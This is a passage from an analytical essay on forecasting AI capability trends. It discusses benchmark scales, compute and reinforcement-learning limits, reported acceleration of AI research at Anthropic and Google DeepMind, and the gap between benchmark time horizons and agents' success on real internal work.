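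The forecast is hard to score precisely because the benchmark changed. Epoch estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, which leaves little room above 87%, and now labels the benchmark "flawed". In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold and token limits and retested important models, whose scores rose significantly although the models had not changed. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that developers have begun to switch to a harder successor. A two-step forecast can remain usable after the benchmarks behind its general score saturate, but not after the benchmark it predicts changes.

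### Is a unit always the same amount of progress?

Progress looks linear when plotted on the index and sharply accelerating when plotted in hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that both plots show the same progress on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability. To say that progress is accelerating, one needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, and AI has no such scale. A pupil who gets six sums out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better.

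The index takes its units from the logistic function, under which a rise from 88% to 98% on a benchmark counts for nearly twice as much as a rise from 27% to 50%. If scores instead rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, it would count for less than half as much. Ho and colleagues found that both shapes fit the data equally well. Lewis considers this a minor problem in itself, because the overall picture changes little. Replacing the index values with the models' ranks gives a correlation of 0.97.

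Hours are easy to understand, but they are a strange scale for capability. Lewis points out that METR's time horizon estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the index, the same update is worth 5 points, compared with 24 for the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the horizon may grow exponentially because the time a person needs grows exponentially as problems get harder, so a model that improves steadily would complete exponentially longer tasks.

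Lewis's explanation of the apparent acceleration in 2024 is more troubling for forecasters. Reasoning models appeared that year, but so did many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the index, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The formula should correct for this, but only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which Lewis doubts. If the correction fails, steady progress could look faster because the tests became more sensitive to it.

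METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. About the shortest quarter are single actions, and most of the rest involve many actions. Suppose one model gets each action right 98% of the time and another 99%. On a chain of 50 actions, the first succeeds 36% of the time and the second 61%. Longer tasks therefore magnify small differences, and Lewis finds that METR's scores begin to rise faster at about the point where models have mastered the short ones. If he is right, the acceleration in the index and the acceleration in the horizon don't confirm each other, because the same change in testing could have caused both.

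Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Slopes would also be steeper if the new benchmarks were simply better at separating models and the formula handled them correctly. His account fits one awkward result in Epoch's comparison of growth curves, since WeirdML, the measure that showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with no join. But Epoch's explanation, that developers hadn't trained for such tests, fits it too. For someone who extends only the trend since 2024, the next join matters more than the last one, because the much longer tasks in METR's newest collection could bend the line again for reasons unrelated to the models.

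Readers of the post, published in full as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, mostly accepted its argument. One wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. Another objected to contrasting the two charts, because steady growth on the index and exponential growth in hours are the same fact in different units. That is true if the conversion holds, but it doesn't tell us which of the two, if either, is proportional to capability. A third noted that even temperature isn't a simple scale, since removing one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists deal with this by choosing the outcome they care about and testing whether their measurements predict it.

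An earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes a similar case but objects less to time horizons, because minutes exist outside the test. It argues that combining benchmarks probably doesn't remove the distortions. Companies and researchers choose tests for similar reasons, so twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only about three independent observations. A commenter defended extrapolation on practical grounds and asked for an example of a trend that was straight on an artificial scale and then stopped being straight. The forecast from September 2024 is a mild example, because its line on the combined scale turned out too low as soon as reasoning models arrived.

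The commenter's defence is still the most useful one for forecasting. A forecaster needs a scale on which past results predict future ones, even if its units aren't equal, and later results can show whether the scale does this. "A model will score 90% on this benchmark by June 2028" can be checked in June 2028 even if some percentage points represent larger gains in capability than others. So can a forecast of a 167-hour horizon on a fixed set of tasks. The choice of scale still affects the predicted date, because a trend that is straight in index points is curved in hours, but a bad choice will eventually produce a wrong date. "AI will be twice as capable by 2028" can't be tested this way because nobody has defined "twice as capable".

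Lewis recommends arguing about specifics for the same reason. Someone worried about AI and cybersecurity can forecast the number of serious incidents or the price of insurance against them. These figures respond slowly and depend on many things besides AI, but a rise in them matters even if people disagree about how to measure capability.

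## What has to keep growing for the trend to continue?

Models improve because companies spend more on them and learn to spend the money better, but charts of the trend plot progress against dates, whether they measure it in hours or index points. Anyone who extends the line to 2030 therefore assumes that those inputs will keep growing at about their past rate, or that a new input will take over when an old one runs short.

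### The inputs behind the line

Training compute is the input with the longest record. It has grown about fourfold a year across the industry, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, and developers now use part of it for reinforcement learning. Better algorithms get more out of each unit of computation. Companies also let agents spend more on each task, and their researchers get more and more help from AI.

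The supply of chips limits most of these. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year. Training runs that grow fourfold a year must use a larger share of the chips each year or run for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely. Epoch also found that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, not final training runs or answering customers. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the search for better algorithms as well as training.

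### If compute slows down

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much such a shortage would delay the trend. Their model has two equations. One makes the time horizon *Y* depend on effective training compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* · *C*)

*C* is training compute and *A* is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If *A* doubles, a training run achieves what would previously have taken twice the computation. *F* can be any smooth function. The other equation, which economists use for the production of ideas, describes how *A* improves:

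d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

*E* is the compute used for experiments. A higher λ means extra experiments produce more progress, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as the algorithms improve.

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. Suppose *E* grows steadily. If *A* grows too slowly, this ratio rises and *A* speeds up, and if *A* grows too fast, the ratio falls and *A* slows down. So *A* settles at the rate that keeps the ratio constant:

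growth of *A* = (λ/β) · growth of *E*

By the chain rule, the horizon's growth rate is the growth of *C* plus the growth of *A*, multiplied by a number γ, which is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and

growth of *Y* = γ · (1 + λ/β) · *g*

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, so in this model γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. A forecaster can then use the ratio of the two past growth rates to convert any compute projection into a horizon projection, without knowing γ, λ or β separately.

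For OpenAI, the company with the most data, compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If both grew 3.3-fold a year, they would double every seven months. If compute growth then slowed to 1.8-fold a year, doubling every 14 months, the horizon would also double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. In this projection, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is roughly two doublings behind the 50% horizon, so more of the doublings it needs come after the slowdown starts. If each of those doublings takes 14 months instead of seven, a milestone three doublings past the start of the slowdown is 21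 months late, and one eight doublings past it is 56 months late.

Testing the model requires AIs that differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families come close, since each includes several sizes of model trained in nearly the same way. Whitfill and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute and got roughly straight lines over about four orders of magnitude. Once each line was allowed its own height, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across all 30 data points. But most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the lines flattened somewhat at the top. Adjusting for how the developers divided compute between model size and training data improved the fit to 95%. The researchers call the evidence limited, and it tests only γ, not the equation for algorithms.

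That equation makes the model's most important assumption, that only compute limits research. In the model, adding a million researchers, human or AI, would not make algorithms improve any faster. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI keeps speeding up AI research without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast holds only until such a loop begins.

An appendix adds research labour *L* to the model, replacing *E* with *E*^(1−α) · *L*^α. Suppose, for illustration, that labour and experiments matter equally (α = ½), that λ = β, and that labour and compute had both been growing 3.3-fold a year. If compute growth halved, labour would have to grow about 20-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company can hire that fast, but the number of copies of an AI researcher might grow at that rate for a while.

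The rule also implies that horizons should grow faster only if compute does. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but The Indian Express reports that METR is confident training compute at Anthropic did not start growing faster, though compute for experiments might have. Still, the compute-only version looks like a poor account of the recent acceleration. Its prediction of a slowdown remains untested because OpenAI's projected slowdown is two years away.

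### Reinforcement learning reaches its ceiling

Compute for reinforcement learning could at first grow much faster than total compute because companies had used so little for it. OpenAI said that it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated how long such increases could continue. OpenAI had published no absolute figures, so he used comparable models. Reasoning training for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, while that for Nvidia's largest reasoning model took about 10^23 FLOP. The biggest training runs of any kind, such as Grok 3's, used more than 10^26 FLOP.

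Going from 6 × 10^23 to 10^26 takes just over two tenfold steps. At one step every three to five months, reasoning training would catch up with the largest total budgets in 7 to 11 months. After that it could grow only as fast as the budgets, about fourfold a year, and a tenfold step would take 20 months. According to The Decoder's account of the same analysis, growth is also limited because reinforcement learning needs many hard tasks that can be graded reliably, and people have to do much of the work of choosing the tasks and designing the rewards.

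Anthropic and OpenAI said in early 2025 that they could not keep up the pace for more than a year or two. Epoch AI concluded that the exceptional growth in capabilities during 2024 and 2025 might soon slow.

By late 2026 the date for catching up had passed. Companies reveal too little about their training runs for outsiders to see whether spending on reinforcement learning slowed as You expected. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute is now very high and may be impossible to double again. But progress in capabilities did not slow. Epoch's own index was on trend in June, and METR's latest doubling time for horizons is 3.6 months. You's argument about spending may well have been right, but the inference from slower spending to slower progress has failed so far.

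One possible reason is that developers learned to get more from each unit of reinforcement learning. Another is that the shift towards it was still under way, in which case some of the recent growth can't be repeated. Suppose a company's training budget grows fourfold a year, and in one year the company raises the share for reinforcement learning from 10% to 50%. Compute for reinforcement learning grows 20-fold that year. If the company spends its entire budget on reinforcement learning the next year, that compute grows eightfold, and after that it can grow only fourfold a year. A trend line fitted during the shift would overestimate later growth.

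### Longer tasks at higher prices

A company can also lengthen a model's horizon by spending more on each task. With a larger budget, an agent can reason for longer, run more tests and start again after a failure. To examine how far METR's trend depends on this spending, Toby Ord divides the cost of an agent's run by the time a person would need for the same task, which gives an hourly cost to compare with a wage. Ord argues that the cost of a run has risen faster than the horizon, so that hourly costs are also growing exponentially, and that some models already cost almost as much per hour as a person. The evidence covers only a few models.

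If Ord is right, the longest task an AI can do will increasingly exceed the longest task anyone would pay it to do. Suppose the hourly cost at the frontier has just reached a human wage and doubles with every further doubling of the horizon. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so a cost of twice the wage would take four or five months to fall back to it. If the horizon doubles every four months, the affordable horizon doubles only every eight or nine months.

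One reply to Ord is that better agents also earn more, and their revenue pays for the next round of compute. In the spring, Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. In November, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, that revenue had plateaued far below what would justify the spending. Some newer models also use fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used a third as many as its predecessor on coding tasks.

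The companies' own use of AI shows how quickly spending can approach a limit. dprkay estimates from a chart OpenAI published that its researchers' token use doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, reaching $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. That is presumably at customer prices, and OpenAI's own cost may be a tenth as much. Five more doublings at that pace would take half a year and bring the figure to $240,000 a day, or $24,000 if OpenAI's cost is a tenth of the price. OpenAI would have to find cheaper ways to do the same work long before then.

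### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that the trend may steepen comes from the 11 weeks METR's staff spent at Anthropic, described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, code output and about 15 interviews.

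METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to new, unreleased Anthropic models. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is wider because it allows for more than statistical noise. 80,000 Hours reports that METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and that almost every version gave a speed-up of about two.

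METR looked for the cause of the acceleration by ruling out alternatives. Besides training compute, it considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted a year. The timing suggested that AI was the cause, since the trend steepened at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of a twofold speed-up, as METR estimates, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it.

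Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and help others go faster. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, dprkay notes, two mentioned hiring as one of the biggest factors in the speed-up, and another favored a non-AI factor whose name Anthropic blacked out.

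Staff estimates of their own productivity are of limited use. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same factor. For example, an experiment that needs a week on a cluster of chips still takes a week. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who know of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them, gave the lowest figures of any group.

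Code output is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), the lead researcher on METR's original horizon study, calculated that under standard economic models this figure implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. The gain is smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of research. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

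### A jump or a steeper slope?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built in early 2026, strongly affects the estimate. The line through Anthropic's earlier models rose 13.6 points a year, and the company placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the line. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord thinks Mythos came from a much larger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before.

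Which of these readings is right matters more to a forecaster than the exact multiple. A jump of 5.8 points, followed by growth at the old rate, brings every later milestone forward by about five months, whereas a slope 1.9 times as steep nearly halves the time to each one.

A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and it matched the data quite well. Another version, which allowed ten weeks for researchers to start making good use of the new model, had a slope 1.69 times the old one. METR's finding on training compute doesn't clearly rule out a jump, because one unusually large run can lift a model above the trend without changing how fast compute grows over the years. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the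 old rate.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, and not the main part. METR says the redacted material made it take the doubling more seriously. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller compared with its rivals than with its own past, which could mean that it was catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested this possibility with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

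Overcoming Bias lists further interpretations, including companies optimising for the metrics and diminishing returns to money or hardware. If Anthropic progressed faster because it spent more, the speed-up will last only as long as spending keeps growing at the new rate. Todd's revenue figures make this explanation somewhat plausible. Over two years, the industry's revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold a year (1.7 doublings) to 8-fold (3 doublings), which is about 1.8 times as fast in doublings. If spending followed revenue and progress followed spending, that alone would nearly explain METR's figure. But most of the increase came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic's own revenue had been growing about tenfold a year all along, and steady growth in spending doesn't explain a change of pace. The spending would also have to work through something other than training compute,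 such as experiments, salaries or the AI tools themselves. If it works mainly through the tools, this explanation is hardly a rival to METR's, though it does imply that the tools' help costs money and has a limit.

METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. However, automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR found no bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms likely to stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks, and it has little confidence in its current view. Anthropic has since said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which is two years of progress in one.

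### No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian-language news report. DeepMind tracks its Gemini models with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute.

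The ratio of those two rates is 1.3, which is the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. DeepMind had only about six months of data after its dividing date, compared with a year at Anthropic, so its slope for that period is very uncertain. The result is compatible with either no acceleration or a moderate one, but it makes it harder to assume that whatever happened at Anthropic is happening everywhere.

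DeepMind's figures on how it uses AI suggest why the effect might be small. AI writes more than 75% of its production code, but the share of code changes that staff handed entirely to an agent rose only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out what went wrong in training. The week DeepMind's report came out, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement because Gemini models help build their successors. His claim can be consistent with these figures, since AI can do a lot of the work without yet shortening the steps that determine how long a new model takes to develop.

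### When to bend the line

A forecaster has good reason to use the growth rate since 2024 for the next year or two, but less reason to assume that each doubling will be faster than the last. Progress at one company has probably sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but most explanations for the speedup involve inputs that can't keep growing at their recent pace.

The next few models should help to show whether Mythos was a jump or part of a steeper trend. The old rate was 13.6 points a year; Ord's reading implies about 19 and METR's about 26. After a year the two forecasts will be 7 points apart, which is more than the jump at Mythos. If Anthropic's models keep rising at the faster rate without another unusually large training run, that would justify a shorter estimate of their doubling time. A similar rise at DeepMind or OpenAI would justify a shorter estimate for the frontier as a whole.

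The model of Whitfill and colleagues, extended to include labour, gives a condition for feedback to keep steepening the trend. Suppose AI does all the research labour, this labour grows in proportion to *A*, and compute for experiments stays fixed. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(αλ−β). Progress accelerates on its own only if αλ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the next improvement being harder to find. With the illustrative values used earlier, αλ is half of β, so the feedback dies away. In September, before METR's report, Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the real feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A speed-up that keeps increasing from one half-year to the next while compute grows steadily would be evidence against that estimate. An earlier sign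 is the share of research that AI does from start to finish. At Anthropic, it rose from almost nothing at the beginning of 2026 to about a quarter by August, under human supervision.

Forecasters should look first at budgets when revising forecasts downward, since companies and their investors announce them well in advance. If developers' compute starts growing half as fast and AI's contribution to research is not rising, the compute model implies that the doubling time should roughly double from that date. If AI's contribution is rising, the doubling time should lengthen by less. If frontier agents come to cost more per hour than human workers, that would be a reason to forecast that companies will start using AI for long tasks later, even if the measured horizon stays on trend.

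## Does success on test tasks carry over to real work?

Even if compute and research budgets keep growing, METR's trend line predicts only how AI will do on test tasks. A forecast about jobs must also assume that time horizons measured on clean, automatically scored tasks hold for work in general. The real-work gap is the factor by which the test horizon exceeds the horizon on real work. Forecasters mostly had to guess its size until autumn 2026. OpenAI and Google have since published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to AI agents. Naam used these rates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to calculate gaps of 33 and 41.

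### How test tasks differ from jobs

METR doesn't present its tasks as typical work. On its running record of time horizons, it warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate every job. It notes that its contractors lack context, its tasks cover a narrow range of fields, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and doing things that no program can score.

The original study listed five differences between its test tasks and real work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, a long attack on the chart. A program scores the answer, so the task has to be fairly closed and leaves little room for judgement. The agent works alone, rarely has to limit its use of resources, and can usually recover from a single mistake. Its surroundings stay the same unless it changes them.

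A test task might ask for a function that adds up invoices, and supply the file format and sample data. At work, someone might report that the March invoices look wrong. Whoever fixes them has to find out which ones are wrong, learn from a colleague that the Lisbon office changed its tax codes in February, and avoid billing customers twice while testing the repair. Lee adds that goals may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

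Witkin also distrusts the times METR recorded for humans. METR found its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. METR paid the contractors $50 to $100 an hour, so a slow worker could earn more than a fast one. It also offered a bonus for succeeding, worth half the hourly rate times the group's average time, and a bonus for being the fastest, worth the full rate times that average. The second bonus encouraged speed only among contractors who thought they could win it. At $80 an hour and an average of two hours, the fastest contractor would earn $360 for an hour and a half of work, while a slower one who also succeeded would earn $240 for two hours or $320 for three.

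Even if this doubled all the recorded times, forecasts would be only one doubling time too early, and the slope would barely change.

Memorised answers are a bigger threat to the slope. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 task families in HCAST, METR's main set of software tasks. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. If newer models have memorised more solutions, some of the apparent growth in ability comes from memorisation. Witkin doesn't show how much the models memorised, though, and memorising old solutions can't easily explain why the trend has continued on tasks METR added in 2026.

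Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the study's authors has responded to criticism of its method and maintains that the central findings stand. Witkin's conclusion seems too harsh on the growth rate, because most of the objections would raise or lower all the horizons together. METR and Witkin disagree less about what an eight-hour horizon implies for jobs than Witkin's tone suggests.

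### Messier tasks and stricter graders

METR divided its list of differences into 16 "messiness factors" and scored every task of a minute or longer on them. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made that figure its main result. But those models date from early 2025 or before, when the best horizon was about an hour, and success rates also depend on how long the tasks are.

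The change over time matters more for forecasting. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and cleaner halves of their tasks, which suggests that models reach a given success rate later on messy tasks but improve about as fast. This was a mild test, because none of the tasks had more than 8 of the 16 messiness factors, and the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

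METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. These tests check whether code works, but a project's maintainers also want readable code that follows their conventions. In METR's 2025 comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the automatic tests on 38% of them. None of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use. Repairing the code that had passed would have taken an estimated 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time a developer needed for the whole task. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) relays a later finding that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems.

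Stricter grading can shorten a horizon by much more than it lowers the success rate. Suppose a model passes the tests on 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 12-hour tasks, and maintainers reject half of what passes, whatever the task length. Its success rates fall to 45% and 25%. The 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to zero, because the model can't get above 50% even on the shortest tasks. Maintainers presumably accept small changes more readily than this example assumes, and they also reject some code written by people. Still, a forecaster can't just scale down a horizon in proportion to the rejection rate. The time a person needs to repair the agent's work is easier to use. If a person can finish the job in a third of the usual time, the agent has saved most of the labour even though its work failed strict grading.

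### Horizons in other fields

In another follow-up study, METR measured horizons outside its usual software tasks and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons themselves differed widely in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

In mid-2025, horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming were mostly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons on tests of using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

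If two trends are parallel, one lags the other by a fixed amount of time. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so with a four-month doubling time, computer use would reach any given horizon about two years after software. Self-driving would fall further behind each year.

The comparison supports applying the software growth rate to some other fields, but only weakly supports applying it to messy work, because most of the tests compared also had clear questions and answers that a program could check.

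### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

A company that uses its own agents can see how well they do on work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave the first detailed figures. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

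Success rates generally rose from January to July across several of these groups. But in the most recent six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The same post announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so this claim is compatible with the need for intervention.

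In November, OpenAI published an update subtitled *The jagged frontier*, with estimated success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate depends heavily on whether tasks completed with help count. In October, agents completed 35% of the longer tasks alone. If more than half of the successful longer tasks still needed an intervention, the total success rate would be above 70%. The share needing help had probably fallen by then, so this is a high-end figure.

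Agents' success rates also varied about threefold between kinds of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for work on environments for training and testing models.

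With differences this large, the overall success rate can change even if the models don't. If monitoring grew from half the tasks to three-quarters, with serving code making up the rest, the rate would rise from 52% to about 66%. OpenAI warns that some of the rise since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. Such changes could also make the rise understate the agents' improvement, since people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length.

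The classifier is another source of error. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier misses such mistakes, the real success rates are lower than the measured ones.

An agent that fails at half its tasks can still be very valuable to someone who notices the failures quickly and has other agents running in the meantime. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

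Google's evidence is more limited. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration, and the company also published a chart of success by task length, much like OpenAI's. Naam reads the chart as showing 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes. Because the chart covers a single period, it can help estimate the size of the real-work gap but can't show whether the gap is growing.

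### Testing the factors of 33 and 41

Naam estimated the newest models' 80% horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time, from benchmarks, using the rule that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double it. The estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI. For agents working inside the companies, the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark horizons were therefore 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

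Both benchmark horizons are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon on METR's public chart is four hours, for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Using four hours would reduce the gaps to 27 and 15. These figures would understate the gaps, since the agents in use by October were presumably better than an early-2026 model, but they would be based on a measured horizon.

The estimate for real work is also sensitive to small changes in the data. We can fit METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two October success rates, 46% and 35%, by placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The natural logarithms of the odds of success are −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.46. The 50% horizon is 0.16/0.46, or 0.35, doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, at 2.2 hours. At 80% success the log-odds are 1.386, so the 80% horizon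 is another 1.386/0.46, or 3.0, doublings shorter, at 16 minutes.

The match with Naam's figure is partly luck. If the success rates had been 47% and 34%, the 80% horizon would be 25 minutes, and with rates of 45% and 36%, it would be 9 minutes. In both cases, the 50% horizon would stay between 2.0 and 2.4 hours. Naam's estimate should be steadier than the one here because he had OpenAI's chart, which covers more task lengths. But the 50% horizon is safer to compare because 50% is closer to the published success rates. The roughly 40 hours reported for the best models on METR's newer tasks is about 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated here.

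A more basic problem is that the minutes may refer to different people's time. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for one of its own researchers, a 16-minute task could take METR's contractors 160 minutes, and the gap of 33 would shrink to 3.3. Google's would shrink to 4.1. If the estimates are for a skilled outsider, neither gap would shrink. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. Naam correctly treats the tenfold difference as too small to explain the whole gap, but it could explain most of the gap when counted in doublings.

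OpenAI didn't time people on these tasks, and its estimates apparently come from the classifier. Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long code changes to OpenAI's Codex would have taken an engineer without AI, and it calls such estimates imperfect. Even if they are right on average, random errors in them flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon, as errors in METR's estimates do.

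Real requests also include some that no agent could fulfil, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. Suppose 15% of requests at every length are like this. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the feasible ones. With the slope of 0.6 used in earlier examples, the agent's 80% horizon for all requests is only a fifth of its 80% horizon for feasible ones. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such cases and found that his conclusions hardly changed. How far to adjust depends on what is being forecast. If it is an agent's ability to do a job, failing to ask what an ambiguous request means should count against the agent, since a good employee would ask.

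Selection can also make agents look better at real work, because researchers can keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to botch, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. I think Naam is right that the gap is large. I also think the factors of 33 and 41 are reasonable estimates of the difference between two charts, but much less reliable as estimates of how much ability an agent loses when it moves from tests to real work. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, says that people disagree on how to interpret OpenAI's gap.

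### Work that needs judgement

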